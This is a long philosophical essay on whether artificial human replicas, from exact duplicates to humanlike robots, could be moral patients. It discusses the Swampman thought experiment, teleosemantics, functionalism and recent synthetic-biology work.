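# Could an artificial replica of a human body be a moral patient? Which bodily features are enough, and whether ancestry matters

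## The question and five test cases

An artificial replica of a human body is a being that someone has built from some or all of the same chemicals, cells and organs as a human. No complete replica exists. Ordinary people always have human chemistry, human anatomy, human behaviour, human parents and a mind. Philosophers think about replicas because a replica could have some of these without the others. Suppose a replica had the chemistry, the anatomy and the behaviour, but no parents. If it would have experiences and matter for its own sake, then descent is not what makes people matter. If it would not, then some fact about a body's history matters morally, even though no examination of the body could reveal it.

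### Moral status and consciousness

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Someone who smashes a neighbour's window wrongs the neighbour. Someone who kicks the neighbour's dog may also wrong the neighbour, but does something bad to the dog as well, because the dog, unlike the window, has moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of an Oxford volume on the subject, starts from the philosopher David DeGrazia's three conditions for moral status: moral agents have obligations regarding the being, the being has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. The last condition excludes historic buildings, because any obligations people have regarding a cathedral rest on its value to people.

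On many accounts, moral status comes in degrees. Ordinary adult humans have full moral status, and most people give animals a lower status. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being full status. The same chapter lists several candidates, including the ability to will (Warren Quinn), planning for the future (Peter Singer), self-awareness (Jeff McMahan) and the capacity to care (Agnieszka Jaworska). A replica that really had all of an adult's mental capacities would meet every criterion on that list. The harder question is what a replica needs in order to count morally at all.

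A being is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) prefers to define consciousness through examples. He asks readers to pinch the back of a hand, hum a tune silently, or remember being thirsty, and then to notice what these have in common. The brain processes that work out an object's shape from the light on the retina are also mental, but they lack that common property. No stricter definition is generally accepted, and Schwitzgebel thinks shared examples are enough to make clear what the term refers to.

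Most writers make moral status depend on consciousness because a being that feels nothing cannot suffer, enjoy anything or be disappointed, and it is then hard to say what could be good or bad for it. In *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) also argue that being alive cannot be what confers moral status, since hardly anyone thinks it wrong to kill the bacteria on their skin or the weeds in their garden. They write that people usually ascribe moral status for the mental capacities that beings "or normal members of their species possess". Whether to count the capacities of normal species members is much disputed, because doing so could give a being moral status for capacities it lacks itself.

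Some writers don't think moral status requires consciousness. On one view, which goes back to Aristotle, every organism has an interest in functioning well. If having interests is what counts, a tree has moral status even though it feels nothing. Other writers base moral status on membership of the human species, or on the potential to develop a mind, which would cover an embryo that does not yet feel. If life or potential is enough, a replica could be a moral patient without having any experiences. But if human descent is required, a replica could have a rich mental life and still lack the standing that people have.

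### What is enough, what is needed, and what is good evidence

Three questions about minds are easy to confuse. The first is which features are sufficient to give a being a mind. The second is which features are necessary, so that no being could have a mind without them. The third is what evidence should lead an observer to believe that a being has a mind.

A whole, working, living human body is enough for moral patienthood if anything is, but we can infer very little from this about which of its parts are necessary. For example, people who have lost their appendix still feel as they did before, but we couldn't have learned that just from the fact that people with an appendix feel.

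Genetics offers a real case of the same kind. In *Systematic 360-fold downsizing of a 20-Mb chromosomal locus in human cells*, Akase, Kurasawa and colleagues (2026) studied a stretch of the human X chromosome about 20 million letters long, with 109 protein-coding genes. Cells with the whole stretch live, so the stretch (together with the rest of the cell) is sufficient for survival. The team deleted 104 of the genes and the cells still lived. A cluster of cassettes 55,000 letters long, carrying compact versions of what was left, could replace the entire region. Introns, the stretches inside a gene that do not code for protein, were indispensable for switching the genes on from their natural starting points, even though they had looked like padding. The team found this out only through repeated deletions.

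The example also shows that a result about necessity is easy to overread. The cells only had to survive in a laboratory, and a gene they can do without there may be vital to a body. Removing one part at a time can also mislead. A person can give up either kidney, so neither one is necessary, but they need at least one of the two. And some parts are necessary only for the job they do. Something has to move the blood, but a mechanical pump can do it instead of the heart. Philosophers call the job the role, and the thing that does it the realizer. Much of the argument about replicas is over whether neurons, like the heart, are necessary only for the job they do.

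Nobody has completed an equivalent of the deletion experiment for minds. Schwitzgebel calls a feature of consciousness essential if it is present in every possible case, whether the subject is a human, an animal, an alien or a machine. He describes ten candidates, including that all of a subject's experiences at one moment join into a single whole, and that every experience is about something. He thinks nobody knows which of the ten, if any, are essential. Studying ordinary adult humans does little to settle the question, because on most accounts they have all ten.

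Evidence that something is true is also different from what makes it true. A birth certificate is good evidence that someone was born but plays no part in the birth. Human ancestry and behaviour could likewise be excellent reasons to believe that a stranger feels pain while contributing nothing to the pain. This distinction makes no practical difference with ordinary people, who have both the evidence and the capacity for pain, but a replica may have one without the other.

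### What makes an organism artificial

Under Douglas and colleagues' working definition, an organism is artificial if someone initially constructed all of its core elements, to a specification, from "chemically simple, non-living components", or if it descends from an organism constructed in that way. The definition includes "initially" because living things replace their own parts, and an artificial animal does not stop being artificial when its original molecules have gone. A constructed bacterium would be artificial even if it were identical to a wild one. Genetically modified crops and farm animals are not artificial in this sense, because breeders and engineers derive them from organisms that were already alive.

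Artificial life therefore contrasts with life derived through an unbroken causal chain from one living thing to the next. Copying information does not create such a chain. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States built a bacterial genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of a different species, after removing that cell's DNA. Although the sequence closely followed a natural one, the new genome had no ancestors in the relevant sense. The surrounding cell did have ancestors, so whether the result was artificial life depends on whether the rest of the cell counts as a core element, a question Douglas and colleagues leave open.

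It follows that a human duplicate that formed by accident would not be artificial, because nobody specified it. It also follows that if scientists built a child from chemicals, all of its descendants would be artificial too, however they were conceived.

### The five cases

**Case A is an exact duplicate of an adult**, a molecule-for-molecule copy, however it came about. It has the original's scars and what seem to be the original's memories. Technology is nowhere near this. The furthest that anyone has got in assembling something lifelike from non-living parts is a single cell, nicknamed SpudCell, which Henderson (2026), in *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch*, credits to the teams of Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart at the University of Minnesota. It grows, copies its DNA and divides. But as Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From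 Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) reported, it is "not alive by any definition" and needs constant deliveries of food and of ribosomes, the machinery with which cells make proteins. It breaks down after about five generations, according to Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*

**Case B is a biochemical replica** that grows up from a synthesised genome in synthesised cells. It has human chemistry and anatomy but is not a copy of anyone. Its genome sequence may closely follow human genomes, but the replica has no human parents or other ancestors. Building it would require a synthesised human genome and a way to grow a body from it, and researchers are working on each separately.

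Researchers have barely begun to write human genomes. A human genome has more than six billion letters, against a few million for a typical bacterium, as Highfield notes in *How to Build A Synthetic Human Chromosome*. In July 2025 a team at Tianjin University reported synthesising 1.14 million letters of human DNA, about one five-thousandth of the genome, assembling them in yeast and delivering them into mouse embryos, according to the university's *New Breakthrough in Human Genome Synthesis Sheds light on Genetic Disorder Treatment*. The British project SynHG aims to synthesise a whole chromosome. Petris, Grazioli and colleagues (2025) took the first step in *High-fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination*, moving human chromosomes into mouse stem cells and back again without breaking them. These were natural chromosomes, and researchers have yet to rewrite one inside the mouse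 cell. Wellcome, the project's funder, estimated in *Researchers take first steps to creating synthetic human genomes* that one synthetic chromosome would take five to ten years and a full genome decades. Even for yeast, researchers had built the synthetic chromosomes by late 2025 but had not yet put them all into one cell, according to Macquarie University's *Hitchhiker’s guide to building life from the genome up*.

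Research on growing a body has gone further. Stem-cell embryo models are clusters of stem cells that organise themselves much as an embryo does, but without egg or sperm. In June 2026 a Chinese team led by Wei Yulei and Yu Leqian published a model called the Disc-Gastruloid, which Du (2026) describes in *Chinese scientists reveal earliest stages of organ formation*. It begins as a flat disc and forms a groove like the one that appears in a human embryo at about 14 days. More than 80 per cent of the discs kept developing when the team moved them into suspension. *世界首个人类胚盘样原肠模型构建成功* (Lu Chengkuan 陆成宽, 2026) reports that their main cell types came to resemble those of an embryo about 21 days after fertilisation, with the beginnings of a brain and spinal cord, a primitive gut, and a heart cavity that beat by itself.

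These models can look more like real embryos than they are, though. NexoScience's *Human blastoid models* (2026) covers a study in which Hani Jieun Kim, Pengyi Yang and colleagues compared four models of the five-day embryo with a map of more than 14,000 real embryo cells. None of the four matched completely, and one lacked a whole cell type. McKay (2026) points out in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no American law settles when a replica stops being a replica. The more important limit for case B is that all these models start from human stem cells. Nobody conceived them, but they have human ancestors, and Douglas and colleagues would class them as derived.

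**Case C is part of a human body**, either a living body without a brain or living brain tissue without a body. Laboratories are closer to this case than to the other four. The first version has only been proposed, under the name "bodyoids". The second exists in miniature as brain organoids, pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. In *Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice*, Delange (2026) reports that such tissue has connected to the nervous systems of mice engineered to lack a cerebral cortex.

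**Case D is a being organised like a human but with a different chemistry.** Its cells, or whatever it has in place of cells, affect one another just as human cells do. So far, chemists can alter only single ingredients. *Researchers clear major obstacle in genetic engineering of proteins* (Dutchen 2026) describes a tool for making proteins that can each contain up to 34 custom amino acids, whereas natural proteins are built from 20 kinds. This is still very far from making an organism, let alone one with a nervous system.

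**Case E is a computer-controlled robot that behaves like a human.** It is not alive, so it is not an artificial organism. It is included because it shares a person's outward behavior and perhaps nothing else. Software can already produce much of the conversation such a robot would need, but no existing machine body could pass for a person at close range all day.

| Case | Human chemistry | Human organisation | Human behaviour | Human ancestors |
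|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Exact duplicate | yes | yes | yes | no parents of its own |
| B. Biochemical replica | yes | yes | yes | none |
| C. Part of a body | yes | in part | little or none | yes, through its cells |
| D. Different chemistry | no | yes | yes | none |
| E. Robot | no | not specified | yes | none |

The entry "not specified" matters because people who agree about everything else may judge the robot differently depending on what controls it. In principle, that could be a detailed simulation of a brain or a program that works quite unlike a human brain.

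### The views in dispute

Some philosophers of mind hold that thoughts get their meaning from a history of selection or learning, so an exact replica without a past, like "Swampman" in the thought experiment, would at first have no thoughts about anything. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system's states cause one another and cause behaviour, not on what the system is made of. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on biological features of living brains or bodies. Others base moral status on human descent, membership of the human kind or life itself, rather than on experience. Neuroscientists disagree about which parts of the body are needed for experience. Across all these positions, there is also disagreement about how much can be inferred about another creature's mind from shared evolutionary ancestry. A last group doubts that there is always a fact about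 where the line between the conscious and the unconscious falls.

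## Whether an exact replica needs a history to have a mind

Most people who picture an exact duplicate of a person assume that it has a mind. It has the same brain doing the same things, and it is hard to see what could be missing. The philosopher John Searle gave the usual reason in 1980, which is that whoever exactly duplicates the causes can duplicate the effects. Searle thought that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, including neurons, obviously could think. Searle's argument that a computer does not understand anything merely by running the right program was therefore not meant to show that nothing artificial could think, though readers sometimes take it that way.

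### No mental difference without a physical difference

This remark rests on the more general principle that two beings that are physically alike on the inside at a given moment are also mentally alike at that moment, whatever their pasts. Many philosophers accept this at least for experience, a view that Miguel Ángel Sebastián (2016) calls internalism about consciousness in *Functions and mental representation*. The best reason to believe it is that the past seems to affect what people feel only through the traces it leaves in their bodies. An old injury aches because the joint is still damaged or the nerves are still sensitive. If a surgeon could return every cell to its earlier condition, we would expect the ache to stop.

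In case A, the original adult has a mind, so the exact duplicate has one too. In case B, the replica grows from a synthesised genome and has no original to compare it with. But a human couple could in principle have had a child with the same genome who grew up in the same way. That child would have had a mind, so the replica, as the child's physical double, would have one too.

Searle's step from causes to effects has a gap. An atom-for-atom copy of a broken leg is also a broken leg, but an atom-for-atom copy of a banknote is a forgery, because a genuine note has to come from the bank. The step works only if having a mind is like having a broken leg, which depends only on the body's present physical state. Philosophers who deny that fresh duplicates have minds think that having a mind depends at least partly on history, as being a genuine banknote does.

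### From the same mind to the same moral status

Suppose the principle holds and replicas have minds like ours. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) give a short argument, the No-Relevant-Difference argument, that replicas would then also have our moral status. The argument is about artificial intelligences, but they use the term broadly enough to include beings that are not programmed or made of silicon, such as those grown from biological materials.

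Premise 1 is that if two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must account for this. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that denying this makes ethics arbitrary. They turn the premise into a challenge, the Difference Test, which requires anyone who wants to treat two kinds of being unequally to identify the difference that justifies it or face the suspicion of prejudice.

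Premise 2 is that some possible artificial beings do not differ from humans in any relevant respect. It follows that some possible artificial beings deserve the same consideration as humans. Whether premise 2 is true depends on which respects are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties count directly. On their view, a being's body and inner architecture matter only by affecting its thoughts, feelings and relations to others. They support this by observing that all the well-known modern secular accounts of moral status appeal to properties of these kinds.

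Case B is close to one of their examples. They imagine a society in which some members began as infants "constructed from raw materials", with no descent from earlier humans, but grew up normally, and neither these people nor their friends know it. They write that demoting such people when the truth came out would be "a cruel moral mistake". The nearest example to case A is the replicants of the film *Blade Runner*, whom a company manufactures as adults with fictional memories.

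Case A is a little harder, because Schwitzgebel and Garza allow past properties and social relationships to count. A mother's duplicate remembers giving birth to a daughter but never did, and the daughter may owe the duplicate less than she owes her mother. They also suspect that the number of duplicates matters. If someone splits into five people with the same memories and one dies ten minutes later, that death seems less tragic than the death of a person who never split. Neither point makes it permissible to torture the duplicate.

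Creating a replica does not give its maker the right to end its life. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare a maker who claims this right to parents who decide on their son's ninth birthday that they would rather spend the money on a boat, and painlessly kill him. They think makers would owe their creations more than they owe strangers.

All of this assumes that the replica has thoughts and feelings. If it had none, that would be a clearly relevant difference, and premise 2 would not cover it. So a critic who thinks minds need a history can accept premise 1 and still reject the conclusion for a newly made replica.

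### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the best-known example of a replica without a history in 1987. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. This replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless insisted that Swampman cannot recognise anything, "since it never cognized anything in the first place", and could not see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

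Ruth Garrett Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, compares this story with her own 1984 version, in which drifting molecules happen to form someone's exact double. She had concluded that the double would have no ideas, beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes, chiefly because it has no evolutionary past. Davidson's objection was that Swampman has no personal past, and so never learned what a house is or who his friends are.

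The two objections apply to different replicas. A newly made case A has neither kind of past of its own. Case B has no ancestors, but it has a childhood in which it sees houses and makes friends like anybody else, so Davidson's objection no longer applies to it by the time it can talk.

### How selection could give a state its meaning

Millikan's objection comes from teleosemantics, a theory that explains what mental states are about by what they are for. It addresses the problem that causes and correlations do not settle what a state is about. Suppose a snake is nearby on 1 per cent of a monkey's walks through the grass, but on 30 per cent of the walks during which a certain brain state, R, occurs. Then R indicates snakes in the usual sense, because P(snake | R) is greater than P(snake). Curved sticks also set R off, so P(stick | R) is greater than P(stick), and R indicates sticks too. If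 R were about everything it indicates, it could never be wrong, yet a monkey that leaps away from a stick does seem to have made a mistake.

David Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, gives the standard solution. One mechanism, the producer, generates the state, and another, the consumer, reacts to it with some behaviour. The state's content is the condition under which that behaviour fulfils the consumer's biological function. And a trait has a function when past selection of the trait hinged on its having that effect. For the monkey, this works out as follows:

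1. Some ancestral monkeys have a visual mechanism that goes into state R when something long and curved lies in the grass, and a motor mechanism that answers R with a leap backwards.
2. A leap always costs energy, but it saves the monkey's life only if there is a snake. Monkeys with these mechanisms leave more offspring, and they do so because of the occasions when there was one.
3. The motor mechanism therefore has the function of getting the monkey away from snakes. That effect is why later monkeys have it.
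4. R means that there is a snake, because that is the condition under which the leap does its job. When a stick sets R off, R is false.

Papineau finds the same structure in signals between vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and leopards. He also finds it inside the frog, whose brain sends its tongue a signal that means a flying insect is in a certain place. Knowing the wiring is enough to predict when the frog will shoot out its tongue, and knowing what the signal means is enough to predict when it will catch something.

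Natural selection never favoured anyone for thinking about molybdenum, so Millikan explains new thoughts through functions that derive from other functions. A chameleon on an unfamiliar surface may take on a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern still has the function of matching that surface, because the mechanism that produces it evolved to match whatever is underneath. Similarly, a brain that evolved to form concepts gives each new concept a function. Papineau adds that learning, and competition among connections in a growing brain, may create functions within a single lifetime.

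Now suppose that lightning makes a duplicate of the monkey. R occurs in the duplicate, and it leaps. But it has no ancestors whose leaps explain why it has the mechanism, so nothing makes R a state for snakes in particular, and R can't be right about snakes or wrong about sticks. Millikan draws the same conclusion about Swampman's whole brain. Its parts have no purpose, so they can't work properly or improperly. Since an activity with no purpose is not thinking, she writes that Swampman "thinks not at all".

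Millikan argues that Swampman's present dispositions aren't enough to determine whom his thoughts are about. His thoughts of "my wife" seem to be about Davidson's wife because she is the one who normally triggers them, but this explanation is incomplete until someone specifies what "normally" covers. Swampman would respond in the same way to her sister in a dim garden, or to a lookalike from Australia who moved to Berkeley, and he wouldn't respond that way to her if her disguise were good enough. We can't appeal to the conditions that are normal for humans, because Swampman doesn't belong to the species, and he has no past of his own from which to take an average. I think this is the best argument that history matters, but it concerns whom Swampman is thinking about, and a being could feel pain even if that question were unsettled.

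Some defenders of teleosemantics concede more to Swampman than Millikan does. The conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* likens the brain to a machine that takes a mould of any object put into it and makes a plastic miniature. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob is not a model of Elvis. On this account, Swampman's brain is full of similar accidental likenesses. He still has perceptions, beliefs and desires, but they are not strictly true or false. Because they happen to fit the world, observers can assign them makeshift content and say, for example, that he opened the door because he expected to find his mother behind it.

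### From no beliefs to no experience

So far the dispute is about thoughts, and it applies to pain only if experience is itself a kind of representation. That claim has some plausibility, since a pain in the finger seems to present the finger as damaged, and someone with a phantom limb feels pain in a hand that is not there, which looks like a mistake. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, reports that Fred Dretske claimed representation gives a satisfying account of the qualitative side of experience, the redness of red and the hurting of pain.

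But if experience is representation, and representation needs a selected function, then a being without selected functions has no experience. Dretske accepted this conclusion. According to Timothy Schroeder, in *Monsters Among Us*, Dretske (in 1995) and William Lycan (in 1987) allow that a living being could be physically just like a person and have no consciousness. Lycan's 1987 account explained consciousness directly by evolved functions, without an analysis of representation, though he later explained experience by representation too.

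Anyone who rejects the further claim can deny that Swampman has beliefs and still accept that he feels pain. Sebastián lists Millikan as separating consciousness from representation in this way, along with Papineau in 1987, though Papineau later changed his mind. Michael Tye at first held that Swampman is conscious but later agreed with Dretske. These changes of mind, by people who have worked on the question for years, suggest that neither the theory nor the intuition is very secure.

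### Whether an imaginary case can refute the theory

Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman feels nothing. Millikan and Karen Neander reply that this reaction does not matter, because teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in real creatures, and Swampman is not one. Millikan also doubts that he is possible. Biologists tell her that large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form when the right ingredients collide, and that cells have to build them through long sequences of reactions. Physics seems to permit a decomposing body to reassemble itself in reverse, but Swampman would then be running backwards too, with his cells getting younger and his "memories" being of movements he is about to make.

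This is a fair reply to a critic who relies on the lightning example, but it doesn't help someone who plans to build a replica in a laboratory and wants to know how to treat it.

Papineau's version of the reply compares representation to water. People first identified water by surface features, such as being colourless and tasteless and flowing in rivers. Chemists then discovered that it is H2O. If another substance, XYZ, had all the same surface features, it would be fake water, and nobody would conclude that chemists were wrong about real water. Swampman has the surface features of a thinker, but Papineau calls him a fake one. He grants that this argument depends on Swampman being imaginary. If many such creatures existed, scientists could never have found that all representers share a history of selection.

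Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. Being H2O makes something water because its molecular structure explains how it behaves. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth, but that isn't what makes it water. A brain state's present structure explains how it behaves now, while its history of selection does not, and Swampman's brain state has the same structure.

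Papineau answers that Schulte has picked the wrong thing to explain. The members of a natural kind share many properties, and the kind's essence is whatever explains why they do. For water, this is internal structure. But swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, agile flight and wide mouths because each lineage separately came under selection pressure to catch insects in the air. That pressure, a fact about their past, is the essence of the kind "aerial insectivore". Papineau thinks representation is the same sort of kind. Representing animals recognise the same thing from many angles, work out distances and edges on the way to recognising objects, and adjust their responses by conditioning. They did not all inherit these abilities from one ancestor, since complex eyes alone have evolved dozens of times. Papineau concludes that similar selection pressures explain the similarities,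 so selection is the essence of representation and Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

The answer meets Schulte's objection, but it shows less than it seems to. By the same reasoning, a bat created by lightning would not be an aerial insectivore, even though it would catch moths. Papineau himself says that history may add little to our understanding of how representation operates today. If so, Swampman does not belong to a scientific kind, but that does not show that he lacks anything that matters to him.

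Sebastián argues that the requirement of an evolutionary past is not needed to explain behaviour. He uses "representation*" for whatever Swampman has instead of representation. It guides Swampman to the fruit shop and explains why he goes in for strawberries, finds that they are raspberries and comes out with peaches. Ordinary people have representation* too, since they share all of Swampman's present properties. If it explains everything he does, it also explains everything they do, and psychologists have no further use for the historical kind. If psychologists can explain his behaviour without any such states, they can explain ours without them as well.

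### Whether learning can supply the missing history

Someone who thinks a mind needs a history could accept a history of learning instead of an evolutionary one. Swampman starts to learn as soon as he opens his eyes. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, suggests that his thoughts may be meaningless at first, but that his brain soon adjusts them to his surroundings and so gives them a history of their own.

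Schroeder works out the consequences for Swampman, who may have no mind for hours or days if little happens to him. When he then stumbles, an error signal adjusts the part of his brain that directs attention, and that part acquires content while his language areas still have none. The theory also has odd results for ordinary people. Schroeder imagines a baby who by luck is born with the part of the brain that handles sound already arranged as in an adult. Because learning never has to select that arrangement, it never acquires a function, and the child grows up unable to represent sounds while behaving exactly like someone who hears.

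Dretske's own theory does not allow a duplicate to acquire experience by learning. Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* that Dretske based thought on functions an individual acquires by learning, and experience on functions it inherits. On this view, a duplicate could eventually form beliefs about its injured hand without ever feeling the injury.

Others have tried to keep functions and drop history. Schroeder points out that someone who uses a salt shaker and a pepper shaker to show how two cyclists collided immediately makes the shakers stand for the cyclists, whatever the shakers were for before. Perhaps some parts of the brain control others in a similar way, so that a state represents something for as long as the control lasts. Swampman's brain would have this kind of control from his first second. Schroeder admits that nobody has yet worked out such a theory in detail.

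### Engineered humans and first mutants

Sebastián also tries to replace lightning with something that could really happen. In his first case, geneticists map Davidson's DNA, synthesise a duplicate, and put it into a cell that can grow into a whole organism, which he calls Dollyman. People who think a mind requires selected functions can accept that Dollyman has one, because his traits are copies of Davidson's, and copying passes functions on.

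If a machine scanned a person and built case A from the scan, the duplicate's brain would be a copy too, and by the same reasoning it would inherit the functions of the original's brain. Case B would also inherit selected functions if its makers took its genome from human sequences, even though it would have no ancestors. So teleosemantics gives no reason to deny minds to the replicas that anyone is likely to build.

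Sebastián has to remove the copying to get a being without selected functions. A computer generates random 0s and 1s and reads them in pairs as the four letters of DNA. A synthesiser turns the sequence into molecules, and a technician puts these into a cell. The result is almost never viable, but it could be a human-like baby, whom Sebastián calls Randoman. Randoman grows up, learns to speak, goes to school and may earn a doctorate. If experience needs an evolutionary past, he feels nothing, and scientists could cut him open for medical research without hurting him. Sebastián expects that few people would support such research.

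Randoman is extremely improbable. A sequence of six billion letters has 4 to the power of six billion possible versions, a number with about 3.6 billion digits, and only a minute share of them would give anything like a human. Sebastián replies that improbability is irrelevant, since the process breaks no law of nature and we do not doubt the minds of people whose parents met by an unlikely coincidence. He is right about that, but Papineau's reply depends on there being no such creatures in fact, so a creature that will never exist does little to weaken it. Randoman is more useful against the appeal to learning, because he has a full childhood. It would be strange if he had no mind just because he had no ancestors.

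Uwe Peters has an argument that does not depend on improbable events. At some point, a mutation gave an animal the first inner state of its type, which tracked something important in the animal's surroundings. The animal behaved accordingly, survived and passed the state on. According to the theory, the offspring's state represented something because it had a short history of selection, while the parent's state represented nothing, even though the two animals behaved in the same way. Every type of representation had such a first bearer, so creatures in Swampman's position have existed many times.

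A defender can answer that one mutant trait in an otherwise normal animal is very different from a whole body without a past, and that a trait may gain its function gradually over many generations. Those answers help more with representation than with consciousness, where Peters's argument is strongest. If the offspring feels pain and the parent does not, while both pull back from the same danger in the same way, then the pain makes no difference to what the offspring does, and it would be hard to explain why pain evolved at all.

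Schroeder also cites experiments that redirected the optic nerves of infant ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed a rough map of the visual field, and the ferrets behaved as if they could see, though poorly. Children who lose the left half of the brain in their first years often recover much of their language, with the right half taking over, and no one doubts that they understand what people say to them. These cases show that a part of the brain can take on a job that evolution did not shape it for. They do not show that a mind can exist without any evolutionary past, because the ferrets and children inherited brains that can reorganise themselves.

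### A new replica that screams

Suppose a replica puts its hand on a hot stove a minute after it comes into existence. Its nerves fire as a person's would, and it snatches the hand away, screams, and begs for help.

If experience depends only on the body's present state, as Searle thinks, the replica is in pain, and the bystanders have as much reason to fetch cold water for it as for a neighbour. If Schwitzgebel and Garza are right, the bystanders also have the same duty to help it as they would have to help a neighbour.

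For those who think a mind requires selected functions, the answer depends on where the replica came from. If its makers copied it from a person or grew it from a human genome, it has the functions that matter, and its scream expresses pain. If it formed by chance, they disagree. Those who separate feeling from representation can say that the burn hurts even though the replica has no thoughts about its hand or the stove. Those who think learning can supply the functions would have to say that the first burn does not hurt but a later one will. On Dretske's account, no burn will ever hurt the replica, whatever it learns.

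A doctor who withheld anaesthetic from a patient because the patient had formed by chance would be assuming that pain is representation and that representation requires a history. The case for the second assumption is strongest for what thoughts refer to, but a burn can hurt whether or not there is a fact about what the patient's thoughts refer to.

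## The view that organisation is enough, whatever the material

Functionalists agree with Searle that a newly made replica is in pain when it burns its hand, but they think most of its physical state doesn't matter in itself. They hold that anything with the same pattern of causes and effects has the same kind of mind. Cases A and B copy both the human pattern and the human material, so they raise no difficulty for functionalists, except those who, like Lycan in 1987, build evolutionary history into the pattern. The view makes a difference for cases D and E, which change the material but keep the pattern, or at least the behaviour.

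### Pain as a job that different things can do

To a functionalist, pain is whatever state has the typical causes and effects of pain. Schwitzgebel describes it as a state that tends to result from bodily damage and tends to cause avoidance, anger, regret and calls to the doctor, depending on what else is going on. The main rival view among materialists is that pain is a certain kind of activity in certain neurons. In its simplest form, this view implies that nothing without neurons can feel pain.

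In 1967 Hilary Putnam attacked the rival view, which identifies each kind of mental state with a physical state of the brain. Octopuses plausibly feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different from ours. If pain were a single physical state, humans, octopuses and any aliens that feel pain would all have to be in that state. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological states have different physical bases in different creatures (Rosa Cao, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, 2022). This thesis, called multiple realisation, became a premise in the most influential argument against identifying mental states with brain states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*.

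The octopus is weaker evidence than it seems that the same mental state can occur in different materials. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that people describe pain loosely but brains in detail. Human and octopus brains have a lot in common if we describe them as loosely as we describe pain, and human and octopus pain probably differ if we describe them in as much detail as we describe neurons. So the octopus may have a state somewhat like ours in a brain somewhat like ours, rather than the same state in a different material.

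A functionalist has to say how much detail counts. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs from outside. The definition also includes rules for the system's outputs. Suppose there are two lamps. At each tick of a clock, the left lamp takes on the state the right one was in, and the right lamp takes on the opposite of the state the left one was in. If both start on, they cycle through four combinations. Two water valves, or two people holding flags up or down, could have the same organisation.

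Chalmers usually treats neurons as the brain's components, though he allows any level of detail fine enough to determine everything the person is disposed to do. Under his principle of organisational invariance, if a system has experiences, any other system with the same organisation at that level has experiences of exactly the same kind.

By this principle, the being in case D feels what a human would feel in its place. So does the robot in case E, if its computer simulates a human brain neuron by neuron and the states of the simulated neurons actually cause one another in the right pattern. If the robot instead runs a program that produces the same behaviour in a different way, the principle does not apply. The robot might still have a mind, but functionalists disagree about which other organisations are enough.

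Critics say that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, so a simulated brain need not feel anything. Schwitzgebel mentions one reply, that a robot is more than a description because its chips have real physical states and its motors move real objects.

The principle also covers stranger systems. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised like a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that this would create a group mind. Searle made a similar objection about water pipes. Chalmers answers that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. Each side is then relying on its own intuition, and Chalmers tries to make progress with the neural replacement argument.

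### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Zenon Pylyshyn in 1980 and Tom Cuda in 1985 had already described brains in which chips gradually replace neurons. Pylyshyn expected the patient to keep talking as before. Chalmers uses the story to argue by contradiction. He supposes that organisation is not enough, and that a silicon system called Robot is organised exactly like a basketball fan but has no experience at all. A series of small operations would then lead from the fan to Robot.

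In the first operation, a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that does the same local job. The chip has tiny sensors that pick up electrical signals and ions from the neighbouring cells. It computes what the neuron would have done and sends out the corresponding signals and chemicals. Next, the surgeon replaces an adjacent neuron. The two chips can communicate digitally, so they don't need to exchange chemicals with each other. The surgeon continues in this way until no neurons remain, and at each stage only the chips at the edge of the silicon region still exchange chemicals with neurons. If glia, the cells that surround and support neurons, contribute to the processing, the surgeon replaces those too.

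Only the material changes during the replacement. Each new component responds to the others as the original would have, so the fan cheers, complains and answers questions exactly as she would have without surgery. But by assumption she begins with rich experience and ends with none, so her experience must disappear at some stage, whether gradually or suddenly.

If experience disappears all at once as neurons are replaced one by one, then replacing a single neuron removes it. A surgeon could then turn all experience off and on by swapping that neuron out and in. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this, and that any particular point for the jump, such as when a quarter or half of the neurons have been replaced, would be arbitrary.

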